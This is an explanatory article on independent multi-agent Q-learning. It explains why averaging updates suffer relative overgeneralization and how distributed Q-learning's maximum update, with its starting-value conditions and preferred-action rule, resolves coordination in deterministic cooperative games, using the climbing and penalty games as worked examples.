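# Maximum-based updates in independent multi-agent Q-learning: why they overestimate values and why they are hard to scale

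## Cooperative Q-learning when each agent sees only its own actions

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents, such as robots, traffic lights or game characters, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent repeatedly observes the situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. In the cooperative case, all the agents receive the same reward. Learning is difficult because this reward depends on every agent's action, while each agent often knows only its own.

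Q-learning, a standard algorithm for one agent, keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is. When several agents run it side by side, each on its own actions, an action's estimate moves toward the average of the outcomes that followed it. Another family of methods uses the best outcome that ever followed the action, assuming that teammates' actions probably caused the worse ones. *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) introduced distributed Q-learning, from which this family descends. Distributed Q-learning finds the best joint behaviour in games without randomness, but it overestimates action values in games with randomness, sometimes badly.

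### The cooperative Markov game

The usual formal model is the Markov game. In the definition used by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (2012), it has these parts:

- a number of agents, n;
- a finite set of states, where a state is a full description of the situation at one step;
- a set of actions for each agent, so that one choice from each set makes up a joint action (a₁, ..., aₙ);
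- a transition function, which gives the probability that a joint action in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function for each agent, which depends on the state and the joint action.

The game is fully cooperative if all the reward functions are the same. Every agent observes the state. In a deterministic game a joint action in a given state always has the same result, and in a stochastic game chance plays a part. (Many authors also use "stochastic game" as a name for Markov games in general, deterministic ones included. Here it always means that the outcomes are partly random.)

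The agents aim to maximize the expected discounted return, where the return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ... of the rewards from now on. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count less. The joint-action value Q(s, a₁, ..., aₙ) is the expected return if the agents take that joint action in state s and act optimally afterwards.

Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2008), in *A comprehensive survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that if a single controller chose for every agent, a cooperative game would reduce to an ordinary single-agent problem whose actions are the joint actions. The difficulties arise because the agents choose separately.

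### The Q-learning update

Take the one-agent problem first. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes this change:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target, r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′). This target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of continuing from the new state.

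Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 2, the best action in the next state has the value 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to 4.7. If the same action next time brings a reward of −6 and leads to the same next state, the target is 3 and the estimate falls to 4.53. The estimate moves by the same fraction of the difference whether the target is higher or lower, so over many repetitions it stays near the mean of the targets, which is why ordinary Q-learning can be called an "averaging update". A maximum update would have raised the estimate from 4 to 11 and kept it there when the lower target came.

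With one agent, the estimates provably converge to the true optimal values. The proof requires a separate table entry for every state and action, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and an agent that never stops trying every action in every state. To meet the last condition, the agent must explore, which means sometimes taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. In a common scheme called ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. The proof also assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, which is no longer true once other learners are present.

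### Independent learners and joint-action learners

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced the names still used for the two ways to apply Q-learning to a team. A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and learns values for joint actions. An independent learner records only its own action and the reward, and runs Q-learning as if it were alone. It learns an own-action value, Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), which does not take the other agents' actions as an input.

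Independent learners face a harder problem than joint-action learners, but their algorithm can be used more widely because it doesn't need observations of teammates' actions. Matignon and her colleagues, who work in robotics, chose independent learners for this reason. A robot has to infer from its sensors what another robot has just done, which is often difficult.

A small game makes the difference concrete. Claus and Boutilier devised the climbing game, which has two agents, one state and three actions each. Both agents receive the payoff in the cell that their two choices select:

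| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a, a), worth 11. Both (a, a) and (b, b), worth 7, are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own action. The agents can therefore get stuck at (b, b). The pair (c, c) is not an equilibrium, since agent 1 could switch to b and raise the payoff from 5 to 6. The −30 cells are miscoordination penalties, given when one agent chooses a and the other chooses b.

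A joint-action learner in this game stores nine values, but an independent learner stores only three, one for each of its own actions. Agent 1's single value for action a must therefore represent the whole row 11, −30, 0.

### One number for a whole row

The two obvious candidates are the row's mean and its maximum. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call algorithms "average-based" or "maximum-based" according to which of these they use to score an action. (The minimum is a candidate as well, but it suits an opponent who is trying to do harm, and a teammate with the same reward has no such motive.) For a game with a single state the two scores are:

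mean: Qᵢ(aᵢ) = the sum, over the others' possible actions, of (probability of those actions) × Q(aᵢ, those actions)

maximum: Qᵢ(aᵢ) = the largest Q(aᵢ, those actions) over the others' possible actions

Ordinary Q-learning learns the mean payoff. The estimate stops drifting only when upward and downward corrections cancel, which happens at the average payoff, with each cell weighted by how often it came up. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general version, for many steps and for agents that see only part of the state. The learned value is again a sum over joint actions, weighted by how often each occurred when agent i chose aᵢ. Neural networks that learn by minimizing squared error also learn an average. Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*, prove that a per-agent value fitted this way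 to a fixed joint evaluation converges to the expected value of that evaluation, given the agent's own action and what it has observed.

The mean depends heavily on the weights. If agent 2 picks its actions uniformly at random, the mean of row a is (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, the lowest of the three rows. If agent 2 plays a 90% of the time and b and c 5% each, the mean of the same row is 8.4. An averaged own-action value therefore reflects both the game and agent 2's current policy, and agent 1 cannot separate the two. The maximum of the row is 11 in both cases, and agent 1 observes it the first time both agents play a together.

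The maximum is therefore clearly better in a game like this one, but it assumes that the other agents will eventually play their part of the best joint action. This is usually called the optimistic assumption. Here, the agents receive the 11 only if agent 2 also plays its part.

Joint-action learners avoid only part of this problem, because they still have to choose their own actions before they know what the others will do. They too must reduce the row to a number, but they do it later and with the full row available. Claus and Boutilier's version counts how often each teammate has played each action and uses those frequencies as weights, which again gives a mean. They compared independent and joint-action learners on a game with two actions per agent, where matching choices gave a reward of 10 and mismatched ones gave 0. Averaged over 100 trials, the joint-action learners were only somewhat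 more likely to coordinate after a given number of rounds.

An agent with the full table can, however, score each row in other ways. In the same paper, Claus and Boutilier tried guiding the exploration of joint-action learners by scoring each action by the maximum of its row. They saw little hope of steering independent learners toward the best equilibrium. Two years later, distributed Q-learning gave independent learners a way to compute the row maximum without seeing the row.

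### Why the environment keeps changing

To an independent learner, its teammates are part of the environment, and they are learning too. In the climbing game, the average reward for agent 1's action b depends on what agent 2 does, even though the payoff table never changes. It is about −5.7 while agent 2 is still choosing at random, 6 if agent 2 settles on c, and 7 if agent 2 then switches to b. Something close to this happened in Claus and Boutilier's runs. The two learners first settled on (c, c), then one moved to b and the other followed. They stayed at (b, b), where the reward is 7 instead of the maximum of 11.

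Non-stationarity creates what Buşoniu and his co-authors call a "moving-target" problem, in which the best policy for one agent shifts whenever the others change theirs. It undermines the convergence proof for Q-learning, which relies on an action having fixed odds of leading to each outcome. It also makes rewards harder to interpret. If action a gives a reward of 11 one day and −30 the next, Matignon and colleagues observe, the agent cannot tell whether its teammate has adopted a new policy, was exploring for one step, or did the same thing as before in a game that is itself random. The agent has reason to discount the −30 in the first two cases, but not in the third.

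Independent Q-learning can still work. For repeated games with a single state, Claus and Boutilier state that the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches one if the learning rate decays suitably and exploration gradually fades while every action continues to be tried. The equilibrium may not be the best one, and they warn that convergence can be very slow because exploration decreases. There is little theory beyond such simple settings. Amato still lists as an open question which assumptions make independent Q-learning converge, and to what, but notes that the method can perform well in practice.

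Scoring each action by its maximum payoff makes the learning target much more stable. Once action b has produced a payoff of 7, its row maximum stays at 7 or above, however agent 2 behaves afterwards. In a deterministic game with a fixed payoff table, the row maxima are fixed, so each agent is again estimating values that don't change.

### The label "coordination-free"

Distributed Q-learning is often called "coordination-free", a term from the 2008 survey by Buşoniu and colleagues. The survey sorted methods for fully cooperative games by how much an agent considers the others. "Coordination-based" methods include an explicit way to agree on a joint action. In "indirect coordination" methods, agents favor actions that have tended to work well with their current teammates. The survey classed two algorithms that do neither as coordination-free, and Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter kept both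 in that group in a later book chapter.

One approach is team Q-learning, from *Value-function reinforcement learning in Markov games* (Littman, 2001). Every agent observes all the agents' actions and uses the ordinary Q-learning update to learn a full table of joint-action values. Each agent then finds the best joint action in its table and plays its own part of it. Because the tables are identical, the agents' choices together form the best joint action, provided that only one joint action is best.

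Team Q-learning can fail when several joint actions are tied for best. In the survey's example, two robots side by side must get around an obstacle without breaking formation. The value is 10 if both go left or both go right. If robot 1 breaks the tie by going right and robot 2 by going left, they collide, for a value of −10, even though each has learned every value correctly. A convention fixed in advance, such as an ordering of agents and actions that both robots know, can prevent this, but team Q-learning does not include one. Wei and Luke likewise criticise the method as a straightforward extension of Q-learning that does not handle miscoordination.

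The other algorithm classed as "coordination-free", distributed Q-learning, uses independent learners. Each agent keeps a small table of values for its own actions, and these values never decrease. The survey restricts the algorithm to deterministic problems. Not every coordination-free method is independent, since the first one requires agents to observe every action. Coordination-free agents also still need some form of agreement. According to the survey, if their perceptions differ at any point, their tables may diverge and the guarantees lapse. Matignon and colleagues class distributed Q-learning's rule for when an agent may change its preferred action as a social convention that selects among equally good joint actions.

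## Why averaging over teammates hides actions that need a partner

In the climbing game, an independent learner that averages its rewards gives up action a, which the best joint action requires. Suppose both agents still choose uniformly at random, as learners usually do at the start. Their own-action values then approach the following averages, listed beside the best payoff that each action can bring:

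| Action | Agent 1: average | Agent 1: best | Agent 2: average | Agent 2: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | −6.33 | 11 | −6.33 | 11 |
| **b** | −5.67 | 7 | −7.67 | 7 |
| **c** | 1.67 | 5 | 3.67 | 6 |

Both agents rank c first by its average, although c has the lowest best payoff. (The two agents' figures differ because the payoff of 6 lies in agent 1's row b but in agent 2's column c.)

### How often the partner must choose a

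Let p be the probability that agent 2 plays a, and suppose that it splits the remaining probability evenly between b and c. Agent 1's averages are then:

- for a: 11p − 30(1 − p)/2 = 26p − 15
- for b: −30p + (7 + 6)(1 − p)/2 = 6.5 − 36.5p
- for c: 5(1 − p)/2 = 2.5 − 2.5p

Action a overtakes b at p = 0.34 but overtakes c only at p = 17.5/28.5, or about 0.61, so agent 2 must play a in more than about 61% of rounds before a looks best to agent 1. The same calculation for agent 2 gives a threshold of about 65%. Both thresholds depend on what the partner does in the other rounds. Agent 1's threshold falls to 31% if agent 2 otherwise always plays c, and rises to 73% if agent 2 otherwise always plays b.

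A partner choosing at random plays action a only a third of the time, and it soon plays a less often as it learns. Suppose both agents have come to prefer c and explore with ε = 0.1. Each now plays a in one round out of 30. Agent 1's average for a is −19ε/3, or −0.63, against 4.67 for c. Changing ε doesn't help, because the average for a is negative whenever the agents explore, while the average for c stays positive.

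The agents would have to switch to action a at the same time. When they explore independently at this rate, both try a in the same round about once in 900 rounds. Agent 1 also tries a while its partner plays b about once in 900 rounds, so it receives −30 about as often as 11. An averaging learner can still reach (a, a) if its early rounds are lucky, but learning typically leads away from it.

### Relative overgeneralization

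This failure is called "relative overgeneralization", a term from research on evolutionary algorithms. A cooperative coevolutionary algorithm evolves several populations, each holding candidates for one part of a solution, and scores a candidate by how well it works with candidates from the other populations. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, used the term for the tendency of such populations to move toward regions where many strategies do well with the current partners. In his mathematical model, every candidate meets every member of the other population and receives the average score. The tendency remained even with infinite populations, perfect information and no noise, so collecting more data would not remove it. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* calls the candidates that win under this scoring "jacks-of-all-trades".

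*Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) describes a two-agent game with many actions, where rewards form a broad peak reaching 950 and a steep peak reaching 1050. With a uniformly random teammate, the action at the center of the broad peak averages about 877, while the one at the center of the steep peak averages about 846 because most teammate choices miss that peak. Averaging each action's rewards over 5 or 20 random teammate choices lost the correct ranking of actions, but taking the highest of 20 rewards nearly restored it.

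Wei and Luke brought the term to independent learners. In their definition, agents prefer a worse equilibrium to the best one because their actions in the worse equilibrium do better against arbitrary teammate actions. Penalties aren't necessary, as their own example demonstrates:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

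Here the averages against a random partner are 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so Wei and Luke expect averaging learners to end up at (c, c), with a reward of 7 instead of 10.

They add that relative overgeneralization needs at least three actions per agent. If each agent has only two actions, partners act uniformly at random, and (a, a) pays more than (b, b), then agent 1 can prefer b only if (b, a) pays more than (a, b). Agent 2 can prefer b only if (a, b) pays more than (b, a), so the agents can't both prefer b.

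The number of safe actions can matter as much as their payoffs. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives a game in which both agents receive 3 if they both play A and −6 if only one does. If neither plays A, they receive 0, whichever combination of B and C they choose. Action A has the higher average once the partner plays it more than two fifths of the time. A partner choosing at random among the three actions plays it only a third of the time, so both agents drop it. B and C are interchangeable, but if C were removed, a random partner would play A half the time and A would have the higher average from the start.

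### Shadowed actions and shadowed equilibria

Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, describe the same problem from one agent's side and call it "action shadowing". An action shadows a joint action if it has the agent's highest own-action value even though every joint action that includes it is worth less than the shadowed one. The shadowing is "maximal" when the shadowed joint action is the best of all. In the climbing game with a random partner, c maximally shadows (a, a) for agent 1, since no joint action that includes c is worth more than 5. Fulda and Ventura prove that a cooperative team plays optimally if each agent has learned the best policy for its own situation, no maximal shadowing occurs, and only one joint action is best.

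Matignon and colleagues define a "shadowed equilibrium" by worst cases instead of averages. A joint policy shadows an equilibrium if the worst payoff when one agent deviates from the equilibrium is lower than the worst payoff when one agent deviates from that policy. In the climbing game, the worst payoff is −30 when one agent deviates from (a, a) or (b, b), but 0 when one agent deviates from (c, c), so (c, c) shadows both equilibria.

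The two definitions can disagree because Fulda and Ventura's depends on how teammates currently behave, while the 2012 definition depends only on the payoffs. Under Fulda and Ventura's, c stops shadowing (a, a) once agent 2 plays a often enough. Under the 2012 definition, (c, c) would still shadow (a, a) if the −30 penalties became −1, even though c would then have the lowest average payoff of agent 1's three actions against a random partner. In Wei and Luke's example, (c, c) does not shadow (a, a) under the 2012 definition, because the worst payoff from a lone deviation is 0 for both, yet averaging still favors (c, c).

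Wei and Luke treat relative overgeneralization as a special case of action shadowing. Their wording requires the agents to be drawn to a worse equilibrium, but the tempting pair (c, c) in the climbing game isn't an equilibrium. In its wider sense, the term means preferring an action that does fairly well with any partner, which covers both games.

Matignon and colleagues place their own definition closer to *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008), which models Q-learners with equations from evolutionary game theory. These equations describe how the probability of each action changes during learning, so they can be used to map which starting policies lead to each outcome. This approach fits the thresholds above, because the same two learners with the same payoff table may reach (a, a) or miss it, depending on how often they play a at first.

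### When teammates explore

Exploration causes trouble even after the agents have found the best joint action. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores in a given round is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each agent explores with probability ε = 0.1, the probability that at least one explores on a given step is 19% for two agents, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Matignon and colleagues call this probability the "global exploration" and recommend considering it when setting each agent's exploration rate.

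Imagine a larger climbing game in which a pays 11 if everyone plays it and −30 if anyone deviates. Suppose all agents already prefer a but explore 10% of the time, and count each exploratory step as a deviation. With n agents, an agent playing a then receives, on average, 11 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 30 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ⁻¹). This is 6.9 with two agents and 3.2 with three. With four it falls just below zero, so an action that always pays 0 would look better, and the agents would abandon the best joint action only because their teammates occasionally explore.

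An agent that reacts quickly to such a penalty then destabilizes the others, a vicious circle that Matignon and colleagues call the "alter-exploration problem". They suggest either making the update robust to it or having all agents explore at the same time. *Kant-Q* (2026), an algorithm for symmetric games, uses the second approach. Its agents agree on a common random seed before play begins, so they can coordinate their exploratory steps without communicating during play.

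More exploration alone does not solve the problem. Wei and Luke cite Wiegand's finding that agents can be pulled into a worse equilibrium even when their choices are highly random. With too little exploration, the teammate's choices in the game with two peaks can cluster so tightly around the broad peak that even the highest of 20 rewards no longer reveals the steep one.

### Exploration schedules and optimistic exploration

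Claus and Boutilier studied how the size of a penalty affects learning in a second game, the penalty game, where k is zero or negative:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 and b averages 2/3, so the safe action b has the highest average when k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier tested joint-action learners with penalties from 0 to −100, averaging over 100 trials, and found that the agents reached one of the two best equilibria less often as the penalty grew. At −100, they describe convergence to (b, b), which gives a reward of 2, as virtually assured. They report the same general pattern for independent learners.

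The experiments used Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(estimated value / temperature). Lowering the temperature shifts the choices from nearly random toward the action with the highest estimated value. In the climbing game, the temperature started at 10,000 and fell gradually. The agents' early choices were therefore almost uniform, which explains why they first settled on (c, c) before moving to (b, b).

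The move away from (c, c) also depends on exploration decreasing over time. Under the simpler ε-greedy scheme, with agent 2 preferring c, agent 1's average payoff is 6 − 35ε/3 for b and 5 − 10ε/3 for c. Action b has the higher average only when ε is below 0.12. At higher rates, agent 2 explores a often enough to pull b's average below c's.

But fading exploration also slows each further move, and the shrinking learning rate makes old estimates harder to change. Claus and Boutilier concluded that their convergence guarantee may have limited practical value in complicated games. In the climbing game, the agents are also unlikely to leave (b, b), because once both prefer it and explore with ε = 0.1, action a earns each agent about −27.6 on average.

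For joint-action learners, Claus and Boutilier tested three other ways of scoring an action under Boltzmann exploration:

- Optimistic Boltzmann uses the maximum of the action's row.
- Weighted Optimistic Boltzmann multiplies this maximum by the estimated probability that the teammates will play the matching actions.
- The Combined strategy takes a weighted average of the maximum and the ordinary expected value. In their test, both had a weight of one half.

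Preliminary experiments compared Optimistic Boltzmann, its weighted version and the Combined strategy with ordinary Boltzmann exploration in the penalty game with k = −10. Ordinary Boltzmann sometimes reached a reward of 10 and sometimes only 2. Optimistic Boltzmann did poorly because actions a and c have the same maximum, a kind of tie that can also make team Q-learning fail. Two agents that choose between a and c independently and with equal probability will mismatch half the time, so the rewards of 10 and −10 average to zero. The weighted version converged to a best equilibrium every time because its estimates of teammates' behavior broke the tie. The Combined strategy also reached the best reward in the long run and collected more reward along the way.

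### When the average is the right estimate

In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) connect averaging with the economics of risk. An ordinary learner is risk-neutral, meaning it maximizes expected return. Zhang et al. attribute relative overgeneralization to agents adapting too cautiously to their partners' noisy or mismatched behavior.

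Such caution is justified when the low rewards persist. Suppose an action pays 11 with probability 0.4 and −30 with probability 0.6, whatever the teammates do. Its true value is −13.6, and an averaging learner will learn this. An agent that ignored the −30 would keep choosing a harmful action. Wei and Luke note that random rewards tend to mislead maximum-based learners, because the highest rewards they see are often due to noise, and that average-based learners are unlikely to have this problem.

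Teammates can also be a permanent source of low rewards. If a worn motor makes agent 2 carry out b in a third of the rounds when it intends a, then agent 1's action a is really worth −2.7, because learning will not repair the motor. Panait and colleagues point out more generally that relative overgeneralization may shift a search from optimality to robustness, and that either may matter more in a given problem.

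Averaging also works in many practical tasks. Fulda and Ventura give two reasons. Agents can act optimally without learning every value correctly, since only the ranking of actions matters. Also, once all the agents play well together, their rewards reinforce what they are doing. Fulda and Ventura cite independent learners that used Q-learning or similar methods to coordinate successfully in six-legged robot walking, network load balancing and box pushing. They expect trouble mainly where the task punishes failed attempts to coordinate, as the penalty game does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends independent learning for its simplicity and scalability but warns that agents may coordinate poorly in tightly coupled tasks.

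A recent experiment suggests that averaging may do little harm when agents can succeed alone. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained pairs of predators to hunt prey on a grid. Some were independent Q-learners. Others shared a table of joint-action values, but each chose its action by averaging over its partner's possible moves. The predators with the shared table coordinated no more than the independent ones and performed worse. However, one predator could capture prey without help, so the task had no action like *a* in the climbing game, which is rewarded only if the partner plays its part.

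## The maximum update of distributed Q-learning, step by step

Distributed Q-learning has two rules. The maximum update sets each agent's values for its own actions. The second rule sets the preferred action that each agent stores for every state, which keeps the agents from combining parts of different, equally good joint actions.

Robot soccer shows why such an algorithm is attractive. *Karlsruhe Brainstormers* (Riedmiller, Merke and colleagues, 2001) describes a simulated team of eleven in which each player chooses from more than 300 basic commands in every cycle, giving the team about 10²⁷ joint actions. Players don't know which commands their teammates have chosen and see only the resulting state. The paper presents distributed Q-learning for such teams in deterministic environments and mentions that an extension to stochastic ones was still under development.

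### The update rule

Suppose agent i takes action aᵢ in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then makes this change:

new Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max{ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ × (max over aᵢ′ of Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′)) }

The second term in the braces is the ordinary Q-learning target, where aᵢ′ runs over the agent's own actions in the next state. If the target is higher than the current estimate, it replaces the estimate; if it is lower, the estimate doesn't change. Amato also writes the rule with a learning rate α, so that the estimate moves only a fraction α of the way to a higher target. Setting α to 1 gives the rule above.

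The climbing game has only one state and no future rewards, so the target is simply the reward. Later surveys restate the algorithm of Lauer and Riedmiller with different starting values. Matignon and colleagues start every entry at the lowest reward in the game, which is −30 here. Agent 1's table might then develop as follows:

| Round | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays (unseen) | Reward | Q₁(a) | Q₁(b) | Q₁(c) |
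|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 1 | b | a | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 2 | c | c | 5 | −30 | −30 | 5 |
| 3 | b | c | 6 | −30 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | a | b | −30 | −30 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | b | b | 7 | −30 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | a | c | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | a | a | 11 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | a | b | −30 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | c | a | 0 | 11 | 7 | 5 |

After round 7, the table holds 11, 7 and 5, the best payoffs in agent 1's three rows, and no later round can change these values. The averages of the same nine rewards are −12.25 for a, −5.67 for b and 2.5 for c, so an averaging learner would prefer c at this point. Agent 2 applies the same rule to its own actions and ends up with 11, 7 and 6.

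One round of (a, a) was enough. If both agents choose at random, that pair comes up once every nine rounds on average, and the chance that it never appears in 50 rounds is about 0.3%.

### Why each small table matches the joint table

Agent 1 has arrived at the row maxima of a payoff table it never saw. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this holds for deterministic cooperative games in general, including games with many states. At every moment of learning,

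Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max over the other agents' actions of Q(s, a₁, ..., aₙ)

where Q is the table that a central learner would have built from the same sequence of states and joint actions. The central learner sees every agent's action and runs Q-learning on joint actions. Since the game is deterministic, it can use a learning rate of 1, which means that it simply replaces the old entry with the new target. For the proof, assume that no reward is negative and that every table starts at zero.

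The proof is by induction over the learning steps. At the start all entries are zero, so the equation holds. Suppose it still holds just before the agents take some joint action in state s, receive r and arrive in s′.

1. The central learner and agent i compute the same target. The central learner adds to r the discounted highest entry for s′ in the joint table, and agent i adds the discounted highest entry for s′ in its own table. By assumption, each of agent i's entries is already a maximum over its teammates' actions. Its highest entry is therefore the maximum over all joint actions, which is the number the central learner uses.
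2. The new target is at least as high as the central learner's old entry. If the central learner has never updated this entry, the old value is zero, and the target can't be negative because no reward or entry is. If it has updated the entry before, the same joint action gave the same reward and the same next state as it does now. Only the value of that next state can have changed, and it can only have risen, because no entry has fallen so far.
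3. The central learner now replaces its entry with the target. Because this entry has not fallen, the highest entry in agent i's row is now either the previous highest or the target, whichever is larger. Agent i's update computes exactly this number. Every other row stays as it was, so the equation holds after the step as well.

The second step depends on determinism and the low starting values. If a joint action paid 10 on one try and 0 on the next, the central learner's entry would fall while agent i's entry stayed at 10, so the two tables would no longer match. If the tables started too high, the central learner would correct its entries downward, but the agents' entries would stay too high.

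The induction doesn't depend on how the agents explore. The equation holds at every step, but early on both tables may be far from the true values. The central learner's table becomes correct through repeated visits. Let D be its largest error. When the central learner updates an entry, the reward in the target is exact, so the only error comes from the value of the next state, which is multiplied by the discount factor γ. The updated entry is therefore off by at most γD. Once the agents have taken every joint action in every state, the largest error in the table is at most γD. After a second such sweep it is at most γ²D, and so on. With γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps cut the error to less than a tenth of its initial value. By the equation, the agents' own tables converge too, but this also requires trying every joint action, which takes longer as the team grows.

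A two-stage game shows why one visit may not be enough. Suppose two agents must both push a door to enter the climbing game, pushing brings no reward, and γ is 0.9. If the best value they know in the climbing game is 5 when they first go through, the value of pushing becomes 4.5. They later discover the rewards of 7 and then 11, but the value of pushing stays at 4.5 until they push again. It then rises to the correct value, 9.9.

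### Starting values and negative rewards

Buşoniu and colleagues state that, in deterministic problems, distributed Q-learning converges to an optimal joint policy if the reward function is positive and the Q-tables start at zero. Rewards of zero also work, because the proof only requires that rewards not be negative.

If no reward is positive, starting the table at zero can prevent learning. Riedmiller and colleagues trained two soccer attackers with a modified form of single-agent Q-learning, using a penalty of 0.002 for each time step, 1 for losing the ball and none for scoring. Under the maximum update, a table that started at zero would never change with these rewards, because no target could exceed zero, so every action would keep the same value as scoring.

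A different proof shows how low the initial Q-values have to be. In *Best Possible Q-Learning*, Jiang and Lu (2023) analyse a more general update that takes the maximum over expected outcomes. According to the survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), distributed Q-learning is the special case of their method for deterministic environments. In that case, their argument runs as follows.

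Let the ceiling for aᵢ be the true value of the best joint action that includes aᵢ. If every entry starts at or below its ceiling, none can rise above it, because each target combines a reward actually received with a next-state value that is not overestimated. Since entries also never fall, every entry converges.

The last step is to show that no entry settles below its ceiling. Let G be the largest gap that remains between an entry and its ceiling. The agents keep trying every joint action, so the teammates repeatedly play the best match for aᵢ. When they do, the target falls short of the ceiling only by the discounted gap in the next state, which is at most γG. The entry can't stay below that target, so its own gap is also at most γG. This holds for every entry, including the one with the largest gap, so G is at most γG. Since γ is less than 1, G must be zero.

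Jiang and Lu start every entry at r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. An agent that received r_min at every step forever would get this return, so no true value can be lower. The entries start at the familiar zero when r_min = 0, and at −10 when r_min = −1 and γ = 0.9.

The pseudocode of Matignon and colleagues starts all entries at r_min itself. That is low enough for single-round games such as the climbing game, and for games without negative rewards, but it can be too high when penalties add up. Suppose that every step gives a reward of −1 until the team reaches a goal, again with γ = 0.9. Two steps from the goal, the best possible return is −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, but an entry that started at −1 will never come down to it. All entries stay at −1, and the agents can't tell a short route from a long one. If the entries start at −10 instead, they rise to the correct values.

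Adding a constant to every reward is another way to get rid of negative numbers. In the climbing game, adding 30 to each payoff leaves (a, a) the best joint action. In a game that never ends, adding a constant c raises every return by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of joint actions stays the same. But in the game with the goal, adding 1 to every reward removes the penalty for each step, so all routes become equally good. Lowering the starting values avoids this side effect.

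It is easy to set the initial estimates too high by mistake, because designers of single-agent learners often do so on purpose to encourage exploration. An agent whose untried actions all have high estimates will try each of them, and the averaging update then corrects the estimates. The maximum update never lowers an estimate, so an entry that starts at 20 in the climbing game stays at 20.

### Two best joint actions

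Suppose every table is now correct. In the climbing game, each agent picks a, the action with the highest entry in its table, and together they play (a, a). Jiang and Lu prove that picking actions this way always produces the optimal joint policy if the game has only one. The highest entry in each agent's table is the value of the best joint action, and if only one joint action reaches that value, the entry must be for the agent's own action in that joint action.

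The penalty game, in which the mismatches (a, c) and (c, a) pay k, has two best joint actions, (a, a) and (c, c), as long as k is below 10. Each agent's table of maxima is 10 for a, 2 for b and 10 for c, which doesn't show whether the partner will choose a or c. Matignon and colleagues point out that the agents' best actions combine into four joint actions, of which only two are optimal. They call this the "Pareto-selection problem" and use the term only when mixing the best joint actions lowers the payoff. If k were 10, all four combinations would pay 10 and the agents could choose freely between a and c.

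If each agent breaks the tie with a coin toss, the team's average reward is (10 + k)/2, which is −45 when k = −100. The safe pair (b, b) gives a higher reward than this average whenever k is below −6, so agents with correct values can do worse than agents that never found the payoffs of 10. A match is less likely with more agents. If five agents each choose between a and c by coin toss, the probability that they all choose the same action is only 1/16.

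A fixed preference, such as taking the alphabetically first tied action, would solve the penalty game with negative k, since both agents would choose a. It fails when the best joint actions require the agents to choose different actions. With k = 20, the best joint actions are (a, c) and (c, a), and each agent's table contains 20, 2 and 20 for a, b and c. Two agents that take the first tied action play (a, a) and receive 10. A joint-action learner could apply a shared ordering to joint actions, but an independent learner's table doesn't show which combinations produced the 20.

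### The rule for changing the preferred action

Lauer and Riedmiller solved this problem by having the agents remember when they found the best value. Each agent stores a preferred action πᵢ(s) for every state, arbitrary at first. After each step it compares the highest entry for the state before and after the update:

- if the highest entry for s has strictly increased, the agent sets πᵢ(s) to the action it has just taken;
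- otherwise it keeps πᵢ(s).

Here is the rule at work in the penalty game with k = −100, with all values starting at −100:

| Round | Joint action | Reward | Highest entry, both agents | Agent 1 prefers | Agent 2 prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | −100 | b | c |
| 1 | (a, c) | −100 | −100 | b | c |
| 2 | (b, b) | 2 | 2 | b | b |
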